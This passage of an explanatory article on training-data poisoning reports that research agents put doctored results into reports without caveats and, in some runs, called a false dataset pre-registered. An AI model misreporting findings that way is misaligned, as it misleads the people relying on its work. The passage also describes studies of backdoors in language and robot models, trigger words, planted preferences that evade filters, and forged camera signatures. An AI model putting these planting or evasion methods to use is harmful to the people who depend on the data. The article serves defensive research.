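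In some experiments, Alber and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on text that was 0.5% or 1% false articles. In another, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. According to Futurism, this increased harmful content by 4.8%. To judge harm, the researchers had the models continue short openings, such as the name of a treatment followed by the word "risks", and people reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages.

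The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests of language and medical knowledge. As with the mislabelled trucks, mistakes on a few cases barely change an overall score. One of the tests, MedQA, has 1,273 questions in its English test set. If ten were about vaccines and a poisoned model got them all wrong, its score would fall by at most 0.8 percentage points. That is well within the margin of error, which is about 2.7 points for a model that gets half the questions right.

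A 4.8% increase is modest next to the effect of a trigger, which can change nearly every answer. The models were also small and only continued text, without the later training that teaches a chatbot to answer carefully. Most of the medical material in The Pile comes from PubMed's archives of research papers, which outsiders cannot easily alter, but a significant part comes from web pages. The experiment is stronger evidence about the tests than about the danger to patients, because it shows that a good exam score cannot rule out planted errors on a particular subject.

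### A word that stops a robot arm

People who build inexpensive robots often share recordings of the robots at work. Each recording, called an episode, combines camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested how a few planted episodes would affect a model trained on such recordings.

The researchers recorded 400 episodes in which an operator guided a robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and put it on a black square, and used 320 of them for training. To make a planted episode, they copied a genuine one, added a trigger word to the instruction and replaced every movement with the same fixed position. They trained models with zero, one or three planted episodes. Each model controlled the real arm in 120 trials, 90 of them with the trigger word in the instruction.

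| Planted episodes | Success without the trigger word | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

With three planted episodes, the arm went to the fixed position whenever the word appeared, even in a part of the instruction where it had never appeared during training. With one planted episode, the arm still moved almost normally but usually failed to deliver the brick.

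The first row shows that the unfamiliar word cut even the clean model's success rate by nearly half, so the single planted episode accounts only for the further fall from 27.8% to 6.7%. The evidence from three episodes is much stronger, because the arm adopted the planted position instead of merely failing.

The attack needed no extra hardware or recording, since the planted episodes reused existing pictures. Three planted episodes made up about 1% of the training data. Bühler and Schutera estimate that an attacker would have to contribute about 230 episodes to reach the same share of a community collection of 22,900. Far fewer might be enough if the attack's success depends on the number of planted episodes rather than their share, but they did not test this.

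The model learned one task on one type of arm, and the poisoned data came in the last round of training, so no later clean training could weaken the backdoor. The planted behaviour was also the simplest kind of failure. Making an arm do something dangerous on command would probably take more varied examples. Anyone who watched the planted episodes would see a still picture for 15 seconds, so even a brief inspection could have found them.

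### Research agents and doctored datasets

AI agents now search for datasets, analyse them and write up the results, so a false dataset can mislead them much as false web pages mislead chatbots that use live search. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested this with unaltered commercial models in *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026).

The researchers took real datasets on five subjects, including discrimination in hiring and the safety of self-driving cars, and made two false versions of each. One version contradicted what the real data supported, and the other exaggerated it. For example, the real records of Philadelphia traffic stops ended in 2018, so the researchers invented records up to 2024 that showed a trend in stops of Black drivers. They wrote a misleading description for every false dataset. They kept the files in private storage on four hosting sites but made them look public to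 the agents.

Three agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then researched the subjects. None of the instructions mentioned a dataset. The agents downloaded the doctored data in 84% of the 450 runs. The false result reached the final report without a caveat in 50% of runs, and with a caveat or a partial warning in another 10%. The agents flagged a problem in only 27 runs (6%). In 23 of those, they blamed a mistake in the data's methods or reporting, and they recognised deliberate manipulation in only four.

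The agent running on GPT-5.5 gave false results without qualification in 31% of its runs, compared with 55% for Claude and 62% for Gemini. Asking for a critical analysis reduced the share of false conclusions from 61% to 27%, partly because the agents downloaded the doctored data less often. They were not reliably better at recognising it. Some agents made the doctored data seem more credible. One described a false dataset as pre-registered, meaning that its makers had published their plans in advance, although nobody had claimed this. Others repeated criticisms of the genuine data that they had read in the false dataset's description.

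The agents rarely checked where data came from unless told to, much like the human researchers who used the stroke and diabetes tables. Gyevnár and colleagues therefore ran another 450 trials with three kinds of instruction. The first was the original short request, and the second added a description of a rigorous, sceptical scientist. The third also required the agent to audit the dataset by looking for papers that cited it, checking its popularity, looking for statistical oddities, comparing it with related datasets and considering whether someone had manipulated it.

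| Instructions | Used the doctored data | Reported a false result, with or without a caveat | Flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 86% | 77% | 8% |
| Sceptical scientist | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Audit | 40% | 9% | 77% |

In 150 runs with the audit, no false result appeared without a caveat, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. Disagreement with related datasets was the best predictor of a high-risk rating, followed by statistical oddities. The audit also advised against using three genuine datasets. It may work less well against an attacker who knows about it, because the doctored datasets were not designed to pass its checks. On several hosting sites, an uploader can raise a dataset's download count by downloading it.

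In practice, an attacker would first have to get an agent to find the file. The researchers gave the agents a search tool for the four sites and told them to use it before searching more widely, which may have raised the download rate. All five subjects were social questions without a settled answer, and an agent might be more suspicious of data that contradicted basic physics.

### When clean data strengthens the effect

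Developers usually mix data from an unfamiliar source with data they trust. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this can strengthen the effect of anything harmful in the unfamiliar data, rather than weaken it as one might expect.

Their main experiment relies on an earlier finding that a model can pick up another model's habits from unrelated output if both started out as the same model. The team told a model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German, whether or not a question mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a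 question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else.

Longer training does not explain the change, because training for the same number of steps on only the 5,000 lists had no effect. Training on twenty times as many planted lists, without clean ones, raised the rate of German answers to at most 4%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model, which one can write as

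trait = a·task + b·trigger

Here "task" is 1 for a request for numbers and 0 otherwise, and "trigger" is 1 if the request mentions Michael and 0 otherwise. Every planted example has both features, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit the data. Suppose training sets a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, attributing most of the German to the task. An ordinary question that mentions Michael then scores 0.1. The clean lists answer requests for numbers that don't mention Michael, and they contain no German, so training on them pushes a towards 0 and b towards 1. Mentioning Michael is then enough to produce German, even in an ordinary question.

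Adding clean examples also strengthened planted behavior in experiments that did not use number lists or two copies of one model. Training on 600 examples that gave outdated bird names, again with Michael as the trigger, made Qwen3-8B answer like someone from the nineteenth century about 8% of the time, and adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised this to 72%. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, clean examples raised the success rate of a visible trigger from 10% to 61%. The team also trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, paired with an instruction that invited it. Mixing in clean examples raised the share of harmful answers under that instruction from 7% to 16%.

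A developer who tests a suspicious file by training a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by merging the file with clean data. But the clean data has to resemble the planted data closely. The effect was weaker when the clean examples were unrelated or the planted ones were too few. The experiments used fairly small language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and introduced the planted data during fine-tuning. They do not show that the same thing happens when a large model first trains on the whole web, where few clean pages may match the planted ones as closely.

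### Poisoning to protect one's own work

Some people plant misleading records in their own work to discourage others from training on it without permission. In 2024, a team at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool that lets artists subtly change their pictures so that an image generator trained on enough of them connects a word with the wrong object.

Programmers face an additional difficulty because their code still has to run. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Train in Vain* that an earlier method for protecting code deterred training only if the owner altered every file, and that most of its changes stopped the code from compiling. Their method, FunPoison, inserts short fragments that run but do not affect the result. They altered 10% of a collection of 100,000 Java functions and fine-tuned several code-writing models on the whole collection. The models gained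 little from the training, and all the altered code still compiled and worked. The protection also survived the cleaning methods the researchers tried, including having a language model rewrite the code.

This is arguably legitimate because owners change only their own work and leave it fit for its ordinary use. They can also give a clean copy to anyone with permission to train on it. But a student who trains a model on the public version without knowing it was altered would still end up with a damaged model, so it is fairer if owners announce the alteration.

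FunPoison is meant to worsen a model's overall performance, and the power law described earlier suggests that such damage depends on the share of altered data. The owner of a collection can alter 10% of the data that others may use for fine-tuning, but a single programmer whose files make up a millionth of a web crawl would have almost no effect on a model trained on all of it.

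## Tests of defences for sensors and datasets

A microphone cover or a check on a camera's covered pixels protects one kind of device, but other defences are more general. A camera can sign its pictures, the makers of a dataset can publish a code for every file, and a developer can screen records before training or ask where they came from. Laws and official guidance increasingly call for developers to take some of these measures.

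### From a camera chip to a signature

The main standard for signed photographs comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera that follows the standard attaches a signed record, called the manifest, of how the picture was made and what later edits changed. Users see this information under the name "Content Credentials".

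On Google's Pixel 10 phone, the camera chip turns light into numbers, and software fills in the missing colours, adjusts the brightness and compresses the result into a picture file. The camera app computes a hash of this file and puts it in the picture's manifest with a statement that a camera took the picture. A key in a separate security chip signs the manifest. According to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025), Google certifies a key only after checking that the phone and the app are genuine. Each key signs a single picture, so nobody can use the keys to link two pictures to one phone. To check a picture, a program recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest and verifies the signature.

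If someone repaints part of the picture after signing, the hashes differ and the check fails, but the check doesn't catch changes made before signing. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that a signature shows only that the signing software received certain pixels, not that they came from the camera chip. Prepared video of the kind used against identity checks could therefore get a valid signature.

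Apple (2026) applies the signature at an earlier stage. In an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro, the main camera chip signs the raw pixel values before they leave it. Apple's servers later check that signature, turn the raw values into a viewable picture and sign the result. Radio interference in the camera cable, described earlier, would make the chip's signature invalid. The phone also collects a signed time about every 15 minutes on average, and another after the picture is taken, so the photograph has an earliest and a latest possible time.

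### A signed picture of a screen

Suppose someone displays an AI-generated picture of a flood on a good monitor and photographs it. The camera chip accurately measures the light that reaches it, and the manifest correctly records that a camera took the picture. The signature is valid, just as it would be on a temperature reading if somebody had warmed the air around the thermometer. Signing the image inside the chip would not prevent this, because the deception happens before the light reaches the lens.

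*Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) calls photographing a screen a common attack and notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis looks for it. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* does look for it, using information from supported cameras that helps distinguish a three-dimensional scene from a flat image. A genuine photograph of a painting or a printed page would presumably fail this depth check, and no independent test of it seems to be public. The signing licence costs $24.99 a year, and in December 2026 it covered still pictures but not video.

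Even a perfect depth check would not show whether a photo's caption is true. Sony states that its service does not verify this, and the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about signed media in general. A signed photograph of a harmless mole can still enter a dataset with the label "melanoma".

### Forged signatures and missing ones

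In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack exploited a fault in the Nikon Z6 III's mode for combining several exposures to get the camera to sign an AI-generated picture. Nikon suspended its signing service on 5 September, after Horshack's first demonstration, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates. Nikon then revoked all the certificates it had issued, and Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* gives no date for a repaired service.

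Revoking a certificate works only if checking programs look for the revocation, and C2PA makes that optional. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested Horshack's forgery on two approved checking programs months after the revocation. One accepted the signature and the other rejected it, but neither reported that Nikon had withdrawn the certificate. The team also changed the date on one signed picture and the location on another without triggering a warning. Some genuine pictures failed the checks, including a signed image from an Arizona government trial that passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

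C2PA runs a programme that approves products, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* says the programme has made them behave consistently. The contradictory results are direct evidence against that claim. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, approval is based largely on what companies report about their own products. Forgeries have also continued despite stronger hardware. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated image with valid credentials from the Pixel camera app, which holds C2PA's highest current security rating.

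Adoption of Content Credentials is growing. Google Messages began to display them on Android phones in September 2026 (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the credentials. A developer who kept only signed pictures from a web crawl would therefore discard nearly all the genuine photographs. Signing suits a hospital or a mapping company much better, because its pictures can go straight from its own cameras to its archive.

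### A hash for every file

An image list such as LAION-400M can include a hash of each picture next to its web address, so that a download program can reject any picture that has changed. This stops an attacker who buys expired domains, unless the attacker can also alter the hashes.

Harmless changes also fail a hash check, because a website that resizes its pictures or compresses them further changes their hashes. Carlini and colleagues found that 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, a 2018 dataset, were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had their original hash. A strict check would have rejected 62% of the available images and left a third of the original dataset. Few of the rejected images are likely to have been attacks, since the same team had looked for attacks on CC-3M and found none. A newer dataset would lose fewer images because the websites hosting them have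 had less time to change.

A "soft" hash, which stays nearly the same when a picture is resized, would keep many of these files from being rejected, but attackers could exploit its tolerance. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites analyses in which specially made content matched the soft hash of legitimate content. Some poisoning attacks need only faint changes to a picture, which a soft hash might well miss.

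Dataset makers could avoid the dilemma by distributing the pictures themselves, but they often lack the right to do so, and private photographs would stay in circulation after their owners had deleted them. No kind of hash protects against a picture that was already false when the makers hashed it.

### Copying at unpredictable times

Hashes do not help with a Wikipedia snapshot either, because the snapshot program records a vandalised article just as it finds it. The attacker benefits from knowing when the program will reach the article. If the program took the articles in random order over 24 hours, a 30-minute edit would have about a 2% chance (0.5/24) of being in place when the program reached it. Under the present order, the same edit would be certain to get in if it were perfectly timed.

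Copying articles in random order takes little effort, but it doesn't protect against an edit that survives for days. An attacker could also try again, though each attempt gives volunteers another chance to notice. A stricter rule would copy only versions of an article that have stood unchanged for a day or so. This would give volunteers time to remove most vandalism, but the snapshot would be slightly out of date. Busy articles might need an exception, since some change several times a day. There seems to be no published trial of either rule on Wikipedia.

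### Removing copies and outliers

Deduplication takes few resources, and developers already do it to save computing time. It would remove many of the articles that the Pravda network's sites copy from one another, and a search for near-duplicates would probably have found the planted robot episodes, which reused genuine pictures. But deduplication misses any planted record that differs enough from the others, and language models can now write thousands of different versions of one claim.

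Outlier removal discards records that do not fit the rest of the data. The hardest test for it is a clean-label attack, in which the attacker changes images very slightly and leaves their labels correct. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the clean-label ones.

Han and colleagues compared several automatic filters on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training pictures. For the tests, 500 of these were planted to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. The table gives the results for one attack, averaged over 20 poisoned datasets. SAGE is the team's own method, and an attack succeeds if the model gives the chosen picture the attacker's label.

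| Filter | Planted images found (of 500) | Images removed | Attack success | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |

EPIC stopped the attack as often as SAGE did, but it discarded 40% of the data and still left most of the planted images in place, a difference that a count of blocked attacks alone would not show.

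In the table, Deep k-NN removed only 225 of 50,000 images, yet accuracy fell by nearly five points and the attack almost stopped working. Removing so few images should not have such large effects. The filtered models may have differed from the unfiltered one in some other way, such as how they were trained, so the counts of planted images are better evidence about the filters than the drop from 95%.

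### Cleaning from 22 verified images

SAGE starts from a few images that an expert has already examined. The standard set for CIFAR-10 had two clean images from each of the ten classes and two that the expert had confirmed as planted. A neural network trained on a different collection places similar images close together. For every other image in the dataset, SAGE then estimates the probability p that it is planted:

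p = Σ gⱼ·e^(τ·sⱼ) / Σ e^(τ·sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the image's similarity to verified image j, gⱼ is 1 if that image is planted and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes the image if p is at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to each of the two planted examples and 0.6 to each of the 20 clean ones. Then p is about 0.83, so SAGE removes the image. If its similarity to the planted examples were 0.7, p would be about 0.27 and SAGE would keep it.

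Across three clean-label attacks at three strengths, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 planted images on average and removed no more than 2% of the dataset. Between a third and a half of the images it removed were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 planted images, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%. That is a drop from six successes to two in 20 trials, which could be partly luck.

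Backdoors were harder to remove. Before cleaning, four of them worked on 90% to 94% of pictures with the trigger, and afterwards they still worked on 13% to 46%. Another filter, FLARE, did better against all four, but the resulting models classified only about half of ordinary pictures correctly.

The figure of 22 images understates the work, because somebody has to find the two planted ones. If 1% of a dataset is planted, an expert who recognised every planted image would have to examine about 200 random pictures to find two. Someone who missed 86% of them, as the annotators did, would need about 1,400. SAGE also wrongly removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images when Han and colleagues chose the clean examples at random instead of taking two from each class. They did not test an attacker who made the planted images differ from one another, which would undermine the comparison the method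 depends on. SAGE would be most useful after an incident, when investigators already have some of the planted records.

### A planted preference that filters missed

SAGE works only if planted records resemble each other more than they resemble clean ones. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made a text dataset in which even a filter given the secret could hardly identify the suspicious records.

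Researchers told one language model to love a certain subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer about 52,000 everyday requests briefly. They deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers looked harmless; one, for example, described an API as "a software intermediary". The researchers then trained other models on these answers and asked each model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite" president. Models trained instead on clean short answers almost never named the subject.

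The main filters looked for unusual word frequencies or had another model, GPT-5.1-mini, judge the records. None flagged more than 6% of the planted records, about the rate at which they flagged clean ones, even though one version of the judge was told the subject and exactly how the attack worked. The same filters did work on a cruder attack that used a conspicuous trigger word, catching every record. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the subject after training on the data that each defence let through. For the first column, the researchers only removed a random tenth of the records.

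| Subject | Random removal | Informed judge | Every answer paraphrased | Classifier trained on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Paraphrasing weakened three of the four preferences but removed none. The reductions were larger than the researchers' phrase "marginal reductions" suggests. The preference for the United Kingdom rose, but this may be chance, since each figure is based on 50 questions. The classifier stopped the attack only for Stalin, even though it had trained on examples from the four planted datasets, which no real defender would have.

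The likely explanation is that the effect is spread across many records, with little of it in any one. A model that has a preference for something may use slightly different words, examples and tones, even when it writes about party lists or temperatures. Each difference is too ordinary to be caught by a filter that judges records one at a time, but training on thousands of records adds up the differences they share. Paraphrasing changes the words but keeps much of the content and framing. Consistent with this explanation, open-ended requests, which allow more choice in the response, transmitted the preference better than requests with one right answer. Draganov and colleagues regard the explanation as plausible but have not identified the features responsible.

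Methods that compare all the records at once should do better, but four of them failed too. This is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because every record in the main experiments was planted, and a method that searches for an unusual minority can't find one without a normal majority to compare it with.

A fully planted dataset is realistic when a developer downloads all of it from one uploader, but much less so for a web crawl. The strength of the effect depended on the share of planted records, not their number. Planting 2,000 records among 5,000 worked as well as planting 4,000 among 10,000. Mixing in trusted data should therefore weaken the effect, though the experiments with German answers showed that clean data can sharpen a backdoor when it closely matches the planted data.

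Asking the finished model directly about its preferences was more effective than filtering. An AI judge flagged a problem in every evaluation of a model with a plain planted preference, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model, so a developer would have many false alarms to investigate. The method worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

### Datasheets, checklists and repository rules

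Users of the Kaggle stroke table needed documentation to find out whether its patients existed, because no filter would have shown this. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet stating who collected the data, why and how, what it contains and what it is suitable for. The TRIPOD+AI checklist covers similar information for people who publish prediction models.

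Readers can use these questions to find missing information with almost no effort, but not to detect lies, since an uploader can invent a hospital.

There is little evidence that documentation changes which datasets people use. In an experiment published in 2021, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems, and gave 11 of them a datasheet as well. Those 11 mentioned the problems earlier and more often. But everyone had to work with the same dataset, so the experiment did not test whether a datasheet would lead them to choose a different one. Popular datasets on Hugging Face have fuller descriptions, but this may be because uploaders take more care over datasets that many people already use.

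In the test with the clearest effect so far, AI agents used doctored datasets less than half as often when told to audit them. The test would be worth repeating with human researchers.

Repositories could require provenance information before they publish a dataset, but large ones mostly leave it to the uploader. A compulsory form would at least prevent empty descriptions, but it would also discourage people who share practice data casually, and it would not apply to copies on other sites.

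### Legal duties and official guidance

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used to train and test "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. Companies that supply these systems must document how the data was collected and where it came from, and examine it for biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose.

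A supplier that downloads a public dataset still has all of these duties. A company that trained a high-risk medical model on the stroke table would have to state where the records came from, but nobody has been able to trace them, so it is hard to see how it could comply. Neither the person who uploaded the table nor a researcher whose model is used only for scientific research has this duty.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It does not name a test that a supplier must pass. For users of a public dataset, the practical minimum is probably to check the files' integrity, screen the records and keep evidence of both. However, *Phantom Transfer* shows that a dataset can pass such screening and still change a model.

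Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Official guidance applies sooner but is voluntary. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's joint guidance of May 2025 recommends that developers use checksums and reliable sources, and track provenance.

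The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, says that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all. It therefore asks them to record where they got such data, including the web address and the date of the download. With that record, a developer can check whether a page that turns out to be false was in the training data. Removing what the model learned from it may still require training the model again.
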